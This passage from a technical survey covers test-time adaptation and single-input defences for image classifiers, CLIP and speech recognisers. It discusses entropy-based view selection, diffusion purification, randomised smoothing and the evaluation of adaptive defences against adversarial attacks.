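| Selecting views by entropy | +18.94 points |
| Combining the predictions | +2.13 points |
| Gradient step | −0.03 points |

The gradient step had no statistically significant effect. The pooling rule also mattered little, since the alternatives Sukumar and Thayasiyam tried gained at most 0.20 points. ZERO's vote is therefore probably less important than its choice of views.

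Entropy selection reached 59.6% on ImageNet-A in the audit's main comparison, so its 18.94-point contribution suggests that the same pipeline without selection would score about 41%. Unadapted CLIP scores 47.9%. Roughly seven of the 18.94 points therefore make up for the accuracy lost to random crops, and about twelve are an improvement over using the original image alone.

### How well entropy picks out the right views

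A better way of selecting views can help only when the current answer is wrong and at least one view gives the right one. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call such a case a reducible error, and these made up between 49% and 73% of the errors in their tests. When they used the true labels to select the best views, keeping the number of views the same, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 83.4% on ImageNet-A and from 69.6% to 85.6% on ImageNet. These figures are upper limits, because no real method can use the labels.

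They then tested whether entropy ranks the correct views of an image above the incorrect ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct view has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking 0.5. Over all images, entropy scored 0.788 with the ViT-B/16 encoder and 0.738 with a ResNet-50, but on reducible errors it scored 0.503 and 0.501.

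Looking only at errors could produce a low AUC by accident. Confident views strongly influence the answer, so images with wrong answers will include many where the confident views happened to be wrong. To control for this, Sukumar and Thayasiyam randomly split each image's 64 views into two halves. They used one half to decide whether the image counted as a reducible error and the other to compute the AUC. The split changed the results by at most 0.003.

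The split rules out chance differences between crops, but both halves still come from the same photo. If CLIP confidently predicts "sheep" because of grass, it will do so in both halves. The reducible errors are therefore still images on which CLIP's confidence tends to be misleading, and selecting them this way partly explains an AUC near 0.5. The scores over all images show that entropy isn't a poor guide in general.

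Entropy also helps a little on these errors. Under the same split, selecting views by entropy gave the right answer for 20.15% of the images, compared with 17.17% for random selection and 84.03% for selection using the labels. Entropy therefore achieved about 4.5% of the possible improvement over random selection.

This is partly because entropy ignores which class a view favours. To measure how much this matters, Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained two versions of a predictor to pick out good views. Both received the same probabilities, but one received them sorted by size, which removed the information about classes. The version that kept this information was more accurate in all 40 combinations of dataset and encoder, by 8.6 points on average. Both versions were trained on labels, so the result shows that the probabilities contain useful class information, but not how to extract it from one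 unlabelled image.

Measures based on embeddings did no better. The centrality of a view's embedding and its similarity to the original's embedding gave AUCs of 0.454 and 0.468 on the two encoders, slightly worse than chance. This casts some doubt on MTA's approach, but Sukumar and Thayasiyam didn't run MTA itself.

### What the gradient contains

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also derived how the entropy of the average prediction changes with the logits. The two-class formula in the MEMO example is a special case of their result. For the logit $z_{jc}$ of class $c$ on view $j$, with $N$ views in the average,

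$$\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_{jc}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c'} p_j(c)\,p_j(c')\,\log\frac{\bar p(c)}{\bar p(c')}$$

Each term compares class $c$ with another class $c'$. As in the two-class case, the logarithm sets the direction and the product $p_j(c)\,p_j(c')$ sets how much view $j$ contributes, so a completely certain view contributes nothing.

Confidence selection therefore keeps the views that contribute least to the gradient. But this doesn't make the step small, because TPT's update rule depends mostly on the gradients' signs. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that the logits moved in the direction the formula indicates only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so they treat the −0.03 points as the evidence that the step does nothing and the formula as a partial explanation.

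### Does the gradient step matter?

The −0.03-point figure depends on which prediction is used as the final answer. Sukumar and Thayasiyam average the predictions over the selected views, whereas TPT uses the prediction on the original image. Only the tuned prompt can change CLIP's prediction on that image, so the gradient step accounts for all of TPT's 6.9-point improvement over unadapted CLIP on ImageNet-A. Huang and colleagues found that further steps raise TPT's accuracy, though they require much more computation. This finding also suggests that the gradient step has an effect.

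These results are compatible. TPT's step transfers information from the selected views to the prediction on the original image, while an average or a vote uses that information directly. A user willing to answer from the views doesn't need the step, and in Farina and colleagues' tests on shifted images, answering from the views was also more accurate. Huang and colleagues agree that the views matter most. With a single step, using more views raised TPT's accuracy by 3.8 points, and the confidence filter raised it by about 3.0.

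Sukumar and Thayasiyam extend their conclusion to MEMO, whose step improved the average prediction in none of 54 configurations. In their appendix, they describe two groups of parameters and nine learning rates, which make 18 combinations, but they don't name the models or datasets that would triple this to 54. More importantly, their test doesn't measure MEMO's actual prediction, which comes from the original image.

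MEMO did no better than plain averaging on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-C it lowered RVT*-small's mCE by 8.8 points, while averaging made that model slightly worse. The gradient step can help when the average prediction is poor, even if it never improves that average. The audit's advice to delete the step therefore applies to CLIP with selected crops, and the evidence doesn't support extending it to MEMO.

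The audit has other limits. It is a workshop paper, and its comparisons use samples of 2,000 images per dataset, too few to detect differences much below half a point. The split into stages comes from ImageNet-A, where a good crop helps more than usual. Sukumar and Thayasiyam also reimplemented the shared procedure instead of running the published code of TPT or ZERO.

### Using the size of the crop

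The program that makes the views knows how much of the image each crop covers, which ranges from 8% to 100%. Methods like TPT and ZERO discard this number. Sukumar and Thayasiyam used it to select views by ranking each image's views twice, once by low entropy and once by crop area, and keeping the $m$ views with the best combined rank:

$$S = \text{top-}m\left[(1-\omega)\,r_i^{\text{ent}} + \omega\,r_i^{\text{area}}\right]$$

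Here $r_i^{\text{ent}}$ and $r_i^{\text{area}}$ are the two ranks of view $i$, with higher values for better views, and $\omega$ sets the influence of crop area. With $\omega=0$, the rule selects by entropy alone.

Average accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 63.2% to 64.2%. Accuracy improved on 14 of them, with statistically significant gains on seven, and fell by 0.8 points on the textures dataset. The gain on ImageNet-A was only 0.3 points. Switching to Tsallis entropy, a variant with an adjustable exponent, also helped, reaching 63.6%. Adding crop area to the Tsallis score brought little further benefit.

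The gain of about one point may overstate the value of crop area. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tuned $\omega$ and $m$ for each dataset on held-out labelled images, but left the entropy rule at its standard setting of keeping 10% of views. Changing the number of views kept can make a difference of this size on its own. When Farina and colleagues raised the share that ZERO keeps from 10% to 30%, accuracy on photos of food rose from 84.4% to 86.5%.

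The AUC of crop area on reducible errors predicted which datasets would benefit, with a rank correlation of 0.949. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call this a label-free forecast, but computing the AUC requires knowing which views are correct. So although crop area can be measured without labels, they are needed to decide how much to rely on it. Sukumar and Thayasiyam also have no explanation for why crop area helps, since their experiments contradicted both of the explanations they proposed beforehand.

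### Skipping the update for most images

A user can keep TPT's gradient step without taking it for every image. Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP's answers before and after TPT and sorted the updates into three groups. A beneficial update turns a wrong answer into a right one, a harmful update does the reverse, and a negligible update doesn't change whether the answer is right. On datasets such as ImageNet and EuroSAT, more than 90% of the updates were negligible or harmful.

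That figure is not as bad as it sounds, because CLIP already classifies two-thirds of ImageNet correctly and no update can help with those images. The difficulty is predicting which of the remaining images will benefit.

Jiang and colleagues' method, CAS, looks at whether the selected views agree with the original image. With $p_0$ for the prediction on the original and $p_i$ for the prediction on view $i$, the score is

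$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\cos(p_i,p_0)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i=\hat y_0\big]}{\sum_{i\in S}\cos(p_i,p_0)}$$

where $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_0$ are the predicted classes and cos is the cosine similarity. The score is the share of selected views that agree with the original, with more weight for views whose probabilities resemble the original's. Suppose six views have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the last two favour a different class. The score is 3.4/4.0 = 0.85, while a plain count of agreement gives 0.67. If the score is above a chosen threshold, CAS skips the update and uses CLIP's original prediction.

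On ImageNet and its four shifted variants, CAS distinguished beneficial TPT updates from the rest with an average AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.609 for a score based on CLIP's confidence in the original image. The plain count reached 0.891, so the similarity weights add very little. When CAS skipped 85% of the updates on ImageNet, TPT's accuracy was 69.03%, compared with 68.88% when it updated on every image. But CAS can't detect when adaptation is harmful for a dataset as a whole. On photos of pets, where TPT lowers accuracy overall, skipping images at random worked slightly better than using CAS.

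Skipping 85% of the updates cut TPT's total time on ImageNet by only two-thirds, from 7.76 to 2.55 hours. CAS computes its score from the predictions on the views, so the program still has to make 64 views of every image and run CLIP's image encoder on all of them. That took 1.65 hours, and the total would still be about that long if CAS skipped every update. The updates for the other 15% of images took the remaining 0.9 hours. The peak memory requirement also stays the same, because the computer must still have room for a gradient step whenever an image needs one.

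ZERO uses the same views but takes no gradient steps. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it reached 69.28% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly higher than TPT with selective updates. Selective adaptation is therefore most useful when there is another reason to tune the prompt, such as calibration. When combined with C-TPT, CAS had about the same calibration error as random skipping and slightly higher accuracy.

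## Changing the input instead of the model

Purification, like ZERO and MTA, leaves the classifier unchanged. It alters the image before classification to remove a corruption or an attacker's perturbation. The prediction for an image $x$ is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the purifier and $f$ is the classifier. Most of this research concerns attacks, so the usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system still labels correctly.

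### Optimising the image

MEMO takes a gradient step on the weights. A user can instead take gradient steps on the pixels, to lower a loss that needs no label:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_d} L_{\text{aux}}(x+\delta)$$

The limit $\epsilon_d$ keeps every colour value close to the original, and the classifier then labels $x+\delta^*$.

Mao and colleagues' 2021 method uses a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of one image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. An attack that pushes an image towards a wrong class tends to raise this loss too, so changing the image to lower the loss may also restore the right class. The method takes 40 steps per image.

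Alfarra and colleagues' 2022 method needs only the classifier. It takes two steps on the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in the most probable class, then classifies the result. If the classifier already labels an attacked photo of a cat "dog", the method makes it more confident in "dog", so it can't correct the mistake. The method is meant to interfere with the attacker's search, since many attacks follow small changes in confidence. Hedge Defense, from 2021, does nearly the reverse. It changes the image to raise the loss for every class at once, on the assumption that a wrong prediction will change more easily than a right one.

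The last two methods pass all three tests for a single-input method, but Mao and colleagues' method fails the test of no special training. It leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but its contrastive loss comes from an extra network that reads the classifier's internal activations. That network must be trained first, and a downloaded classifier doesn't normally come with one. The released code also takes the "different images" from the same test batch, which breaks the one-input rule, although a fixed set of stored images could replace them.

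### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During its training, a program mixes each image with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

and the model learns to undo the mixing, for values of $\bar\alpha_t$ from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (hardly any image). DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such a model as a purifier:

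1. Choose a moderate noise level and mix the test image with noise.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that level until the noise is gone.
3. Classify the result with the unchanged classifier.

The added noise should mask the attacker's perturbation but leave the object recognisable. For example, if pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while an attack limited to 8 of 255 brightness levels changes each value by at most 0.06. Too little noise leaves part of the attack in place, and too much may make the diffusion model generate a different object.

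Corruptions are harder to cover with added noise than attacks are, because fog or heavy blur changes an image much more. Gao and colleagues' diffusion-driven adaptation, also from 2022, therefore guides each denoising step by pulling a coarse, blurred version of the emerging image towards the same coarse version of the input. This preserves the overall layout while the diffusion model supplies the fine detail. The method then averages the classifier's predictions on the original and repaired images, which limits the damage when the repair goes wrong. This design suits noise better than fog, because fog alters the coarse structure that the guidance preserves.

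Both are single-input methods because they work on one image at a time, keep nothing for the next and need no change to the classifier. However, they need a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the classifier. Users can download one for ImageNet, but a hospital with a classifier for its own scans may have to train one, which requires the data and computation that single-input methods are supposed to make unnecessary.

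### A guarantee from many noisy copies

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. This requires more computation but gives a proof that no small perturbation can change the answer. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) class it as a static test-time defence because it treats every input the same way. They note that no deterministic static defence has a comparable theoretical basis.

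Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if $p_A$ is above one half, the vote cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

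The formula comes from the worst classifier that is consistent with $p_A$, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the image a distance $r$ towards that boundary lowers the winning class's share of the noisy copies to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

and this reaches one half exactly when $r=R$. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ loses its majority later or not at all.

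With $\sigma=0.25$ on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$. At a distance of 0.2, the winning class is still guaranteed at least 68% of the vote. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation of length 0.32, spread evenly, changes each value by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. An attack that may change every value by 8 levels can reach a length of 1.74, far outside the guaranteed radius.

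The user has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.375. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is only 0.95. A large guaranteed radius therefore needs either many more runs or more noise.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. If one names the right class on only 40% of the noisy copies, there is nothing to certify. The original approach was to train the classifier specially on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a separately trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any function, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier combined. Carlini and colleagues later used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, with a single denoising step. The user only has to match its noise level to $\sigma$, which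 requires $\sigma^2=(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, so $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.8.

Like DiffPure, this version works on a single input and needs a suitable second model. It guarantees that a perturbation within the radius won't change the answer, whatever the attacker knows, but the answer may still be wrong.

### A random forest that fails the test

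*Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (Cohen and Giryes, 2021) also keeps the classifier's weights unchanged. The defence makes altered copies of an image, runs the classifier on all of them, and passes the logits to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label.

To train the forest, Cohen and Giryes attack a set of labelled images in ten ways, make altered copies of the clean and attacked versions, and teach it to predict the true labels from the resulting logits. Once the forest is trained, the defence needs only one test image at a time and keeps nothing for the next, but it does not meet the requirement of no special training. It resembles adversarial training, except that it uses the attacked examples to train a second classifier instead of the original one.

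The learned view weights described earlier also come from labelled data, so the boundary is partly a matter of degree. Those weights only set how much each alteration counts, and the answer still comes from the classifier's own probabilities, whereas a forest can learn to map any pattern of logits to any class.

### Nine defences under attacks designed for them

A defence that withstands an ordinary attack may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that run an iterative computation for each input, some altering the image and others the model or its activations. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier, the defence and any extra networks, except the random numbers drawn.

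The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or up to 2/255 in the row for corrected activations. The last column gives the same classifier's robust accuracy without the defence. Running times are relative to the undefended classifier's.

| What the defence does | Cost | Claimed | Re-measured | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stabilising layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
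| Moves the image towards what a jointly trained network treats as clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Raises confidence in the first answer (Alfarra and colleagues) | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Lowers a separate detector's estimate that the image is attacked | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Raises the loss for all classes (Hedge Defense) | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrects activations layer by layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
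| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Lowers a contrastive loss (Mao and colleagues) | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

(For the corrected activations, the "claimed" figure is Croce and colleagues' own rerun of the original test. The defence's paper had reported 50%.)

All nine defences did worse than claimed, and four had less than half their claimed robustness. Five of the nine started from a classifier that adversarial training had already made robust. None of these five improved the classifier's robustness, and four slightly reduced it. The median defence needed 46 times as much computation as the classifier alone.

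The most interesting exception is Yoon and colleagues' 2021 defence, an earlier method related to DiffPure. It adds noise to the image, takes ten denoising steps, repeats the process ten times and averages the predictions. The original evaluation used a rough approximation of the purifier's gradient. When Croce and colleagues computed the gradient directly and averaged it over many random runs, robust accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7%. This is still a gain for an ordinary classifier, which would otherwise have zero robust accuracy, but the robustly trained classifiers in the table reach between 49% and 67% without a purifier.

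### Why a defence that reacts is hard to evaluate

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because it counts every image that withstood the attacks researchers tried. Standard attacks on a fixed network follow the gradient of the loss back to the pixels and usually come close to the worst case.

A purifier forces a gradient-based attacker to differentiate through the purification step as well as the model. Purification may itself involve dozens of optimisation steps, and the gradient through all of them can vanish, explode or be undefined. The attack then fails because it has no useful gradient to follow, even if a harmful perturbation exists. If the purifier also adds random noise, a perturbation that succeeds once may fail on the next run, so the attacker has to average over many runs to see which changes help.

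Computation also limits the tests. Croce and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack on the slowest defence, which takes 518 times as long as ordinary classification, so attacking a single image was equivalent to at least half a million ordinary predictions. They also had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50 to test Mao and colleagues' method on one graphics processor.

Some of the inflated claims had a simpler cause. Researchers often attacked the classifier without its defence, then tested the defended classifier on the resulting images. AutoAttack, a widely used attack program, by default returns the original image when it finds no successful perturbation, so with a robust classifier, most of these images were clean. For the defence with the stabilising layer, robust accuracy was 60.9% on the images AutoAttack returned, but 52.2% when researchers used the most damaging perturbations, whether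 or not they had fooled the undefended classifier.

No single attack was best against all nine defences, so an evaluator has to find a suitable one for each. If an attack designed for the defence does less damage than a generic one, the designed attack is probably flawed, because it was built with more information. Croce and colleagues still consider adaptive defences promising, partly because extra work for the defender might mean even more work for the attacker.

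### Defences for CLIP

Without a defence, CLIP's accuracy under attack is close to zero. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many defences that need only a single image, but most tests assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, alter the image using CLIP's image encoder alone. Their method, TTC, relies on an oddity they call "false stability". A small amount of random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than it moves that of a clean one. With $f$ for the image encoder and $n$ for the noise, they measure the movement as

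$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and keeps only the random noise. Otherwise, it takes two gradient steps on the pixels to push the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, on the theory that the attacker has trapped the image in a bad region.

Across 16 datasets, TTC raised accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% under attacks that changed each colour value by up to 1/255. Average accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 points, but on ImageNet it fell by 10.3 points. Averaging predictions over nine flips and crops reached 33.3% on attacked images without lowering average clean accuracy, though the results varied more between runs. When attacks could be four times as large, TTC's accuracy dropped to 20.6%, even with more steps.

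*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) identifies this sensitivity as a general weakness. According to the paper, a fixed-size correction is too weak for strong attacks and too strong for mild ones, and the defender can't know in advance which kind will arrive.

The attacker in TTC's main tests has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know that the user runs TTC. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to test-time defences can get around them.

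R-TPT, a version of test-time prompt tuning (TPT), makes the same assumption. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain that TPT fails because an attacked image usually gets a confident wrong prediction, which passes confidence selection and distorts the average. Minimising TPT's loss, the entropy of that average, then pulls the other views towards the wrong class. R-TPT drops the part of this loss that penalises disagreement between views. That leaves the conditional entropy, which the MEMO paper tried as an alternative objective, but R-TPT computes it over the selected views.

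After one step on the prompt, R-TPT answers from all the views instead of the original image. Each view gets a reliability score, the average similarity between its embedding $\mathbf v_i$ and those of its $K$ nearest neighbours $\mathcal N_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\in\mathcal N_i}\cos(\mathbf v_i,\mathbf v_k)$$

Views with higher scores get more weight in the average. The attacked original usually lies far from its altered copies, so its weight is close to zero.

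Sheng and colleagues tested the parts separately on CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The table gives average accuracy over ImageNet and its four shifted variants.

| Version | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| Gradient step only | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain average over views | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Average weighted by reliability | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| Gradient step and weighted average (R-TPT) | 47.1% | 35.4% |

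Plain averaging provides most of the protection, probably because a perturbation computed for one arrangement of pixels loses much of its effect when the image changes. The gradient step mainly improves accuracy on clean images. R-TPT took 0.58 seconds per image with 64 views. With 16 views, it took 0.20 seconds and lost only one point of robust accuracy on a dataset of human actions.

With the ViT-B/16 encoder and attacks four times as large, R-TPT averaged 43.7% on seven specialised datasets, compared with 35.2% for plain averaging and zero for CLIP. (This leaves out an eighth dataset, of aircraft, for which the paper lists identical clean and attacked accuracy for every method, apparently by mistake.)

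### How much the hidden defence matters

Sheng and colleagues argue that their assumption is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but don't know what a particular user has added to it. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who prepares images for many unknown targets, but less so once a defence is published and widely used.

Two other defences rely on the same assumption. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that average robust accuracy rises by 52.4 points against attackers who have CLIP's weights but don't know about the defence, while accuracy on clean images falls by 1.1 points. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which proposes a better rule for deciding when to intervene, also attacks CLIP before adding the defence, and calls this the standard "white-box" setting. The term can mislead because a white-box attacker in Croce and colleagues' study also knows the defence.

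The 2022 results suggest how large this difference can be. The purifier with the separate detector scored 56.0% against attacks made for the bare classifier, 6.7 points better than the classifier alone. Against attacks on the full system, it scored 43.8%, 5.5 points worse than the classifier alone. Averaging over views has a similar history. Cohen and Giryes note that earlier researchers proposed random image transformations as a defence, but attacks that accounted for the transformations defeated them. The robust accuracies of TTC and R-TPT therefore measure protection against an attacker who doesn't account for the defence, and one who does could probably lower them considerably.

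Single-input defences have one security advantage over online adaptation, because an attacked image can't damage the predictions for later, clean images. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, try to reduce this damage in online adaptation with SAFER, which pools predictions over views before each update. They assume an attacker who prepares images in advance on a different model and doesn't know the defence. SAFER isn't a single-input method, because it runs on top of online adaptation and computes its reliability scores from a batch.

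### Purifying the embedding

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claims and has a stronger test. The method alters CLIP's embedding of the image instead of its pixels. The researchers found that even an advanced diffusion model barely distinguished clean from attacked images by their pixels, while measures based on CLIP's embeddings separated them much better. One version of CLIPure uses a diffusion model for embeddings from the image generator DALL·E 2. The other needs no second model, so it is at least a hundred times faster than purifiers that use a generative model. It moves the embedding towards that of the unfinished sentence "a photo of a." Both versions treat each image separately and use an ordinary CLIP model.

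The reported robust accuracy on ImageNet is 72.6% for attacks of up to 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier method. The researchers used AutoAttack, which they describe as adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence. But AutoAttack was built for fixed networks, and Croce and colleagues warn that such attacks may not work against defences that react to the input.

The simpler version also raises a question about how it works. With $\mathbf v$ for the image's embedding, $\mathbf b$ for that of the unfinished sentence and $\mathbf w_c$ for that of class $c$, a small step towards $\mathbf b$ changes the class scores, apart from a common factor, to

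$$\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf w_c + \lambda\,\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf w_c$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the size of the step. The added term favours the same classes for every image, and only its strength varies. Such a shift could rescue images that an attack has pushed just over a class boundary, but it is hard to see how it would undo attacks that push images far into many different wrong classes. An attack designed specifically for CLIPure, by researchers outside the team, would be a better test of the 72.6% figure.

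## Speech recognisers and language models

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, so its output is a sequence instead of a single class. Researchers have adapted recognisers to one recording much as MEMO adapts a classifier to one image, but the entropy of a sequence is harder to calculate.

### Entropy over a sequence

A model that generates text does so in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it outputs a probability for every possible next token. In an autoregressive model, these probabilities depend on the tokens chosen so far. With $q$ for the input and $y$ for the whole output, the probability of a sequence is

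$$\pi_\theta(y|q) = \prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,q, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before step $t$.

Suppose a speaker says "an athlete" in a noisy room. The recogniser gives the first token "an" a probability of 0.6 and "in" 0.4. After "an", it is fairly sure how to continue, with 0.9 for one option and 0.1 for another. After "in", it gives two options 0.5 each. The first step has an entropy of 0.673, but the second has an entropy of either 0.325 or 0.693, depending on the first token. The entropy of the whole output weights each case by its probability:

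$$0.673 + 0.6\times0.325 + 0.4\times0.693 = 1.145$$

With 1,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{30}$ sequences of ten tokens, so no program can calculate this sum directly for a real recogniser. A program has to estimate the entropy from one or a few sequences instead.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) recognisers, named after their training loss, avoid this problem. They divide the recording into short frames and give each frame a distribution over characters plus a "blank", which means no new character. These distributions don't depend on the characters chosen for other frames, so a program can add up or average their entropies.

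### SUTA: adapting to one utterance

Lin, Li and Lee (2022), in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*, introduced SUTA, the first such method for speech recognition. It goes through six steps for each utterance:

1. Run the recogniser on the recording to get logits for every frame.
2. Divide the logits by a temperature of 2.5 and convert them into probabilities.
3. Leave out the frames whose most probable character is the blank, since these would dominate the average.
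4. Take a gradient step to lower a loss over the remaining frames.
5. Repeat until the model has taken ten steps, then transcribe the recording.
6. Go back to the original weights for the next utterance.

The loss combines the average entropy of the frames with a second measure, called minimum class confusion:

$$L = 0.3\,L_{\text{em}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{mcc}}, \qquad L_{\text{mcc}} = \sum_{j}\sum_{j'\neq j}\sum_i P_{ij}P_{ij'}$$

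Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of character $j$ in frame $i$. The second measure is high when two characters, such as "m" and "n", share the probability in the same frames. Because each frame's probabilities add up to one, it equals $\sum_i(1-\sum_j P_{ij}^2)$, which is zero when the model is certain of the character in every frame. It therefore falls as the model becomes more confident, much as entropy does. Either measure alone works nearly as well as both together.

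SUTA doesn't need altered copies because one recording already provides many frames. It changes the layer-normalisation parameters and the convolutional layers that process the raw sound. Most speech recognisers have no batch normalisation, so they have no stored statistics to correct.

The usual score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. Lin and colleagues tested SUTA on wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser trained on audiobooks from LibriSpeech:

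| Recordings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, harder test set | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with mild artificial noise | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| The same with stronger noise | 24.4% | 16.7% |
| CHiME-3 (noisy surroundings) | 31.2% | 25.0% |
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| TED talks | 13.2% | 11.9% |

The largest gain is on the recordings that the researchers used to choose SUTA's settings, so the last three rows are better evidence. SUTA also removed about 15% of the errors in the first row, where the dataset did not change. That is the same share as on Common Voice, so not all of its benefit comes from correcting distribution shift.

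The temperature matters more than the exact loss. Without it, the error rate on CHiME-3 fell from 31.2% to only 29.9%, while a temperature of 2.5 reduced it to 25.0%. Confident frames have almost no entropy gradient, so without a temperature the uncertain frames, which are the least reliable, determine the update. Changing every weight in the model gave an error rate of 26.7%, which was worse than changing only the selected layers.

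Ten steps of SUTA took about 0.115 seconds per second of audio. SUTA helped less on utterances shorter than two seconds, removing about 12% of the errors, compared with around 17.5% on longer ones. Short recordings contain few different characters, which makes it easier for the model to lower entropy by favouring one of them.

### SGEM: choosing a transcript first

SUTA relies on greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. This can commit the recogniser to a good first token that has no good continuation. *SGEM* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) instead uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial transcripts at each step and chooses the best complete one. For two of its three recognisers, a separate language model also helps score the candidates.

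SGEM then runs the recogniser along the chosen transcript and lowers the uncertainty at each step, so its loss still has one term per token. It measures uncertainty with Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. As $\alpha$ grows, it depends more on the most probable token. SGEM sets $\alpha$ to 1.25 or 1.5 and adds a term that further lowers the probabilities of tokens that are already very unlikely. Like SUTA, it resets the model after each utterance.

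The table gives average word error rates over 12 datasets. Conformer and Transducer are two other types of recogniser.

| Recogniser | No adaptation | SUTA | SGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 41.4% | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Conformer | 43.1% | 39.3% | 38.4% |
| Transducer | 22.4% | 20.8% | 20.6% |

SGEM's advantage over SUTA is small, and beam search accounts for little of it. On CHiME-3, replacing greedy decoding with beam search while keeping the rest of SGEM lowered the error rate by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

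Both methods can also increase errors when the recogniser is already very inaccurate. On recordings with noise from neighbours, wav2vec 2.0 with beam search had an error rate of 91.6%. SUTA raised it to 107.9% and SGEM to 106.7%. A likely reason is that nearly all the words were wrong, so making the recogniser more confident mostly reinforced its mistakes.

*LI-TTA* (2024) uses a language model to correct the transcript, then adapts the recogniser towards the corrected version while also lowering the usual loss. Like DiffTPT and the purifiers, it works on one input but needs a second pretrained model.

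### The missing half of the gradient

Lowering the entropy along one transcript is different from lowering the entropy of the whole output. In the "an athlete" example, a program that follows the greedy choice computes 0.673 + 0.325 = 0.998 and leaves out the continuations of "in". The entropy of the whole output also depends on how likely each path is. If the probability of "an" rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the second-step distributions stay the same, the expected entropy of the second step falls from 0.472 to 0.435, because the model takes the uncertain path less often.

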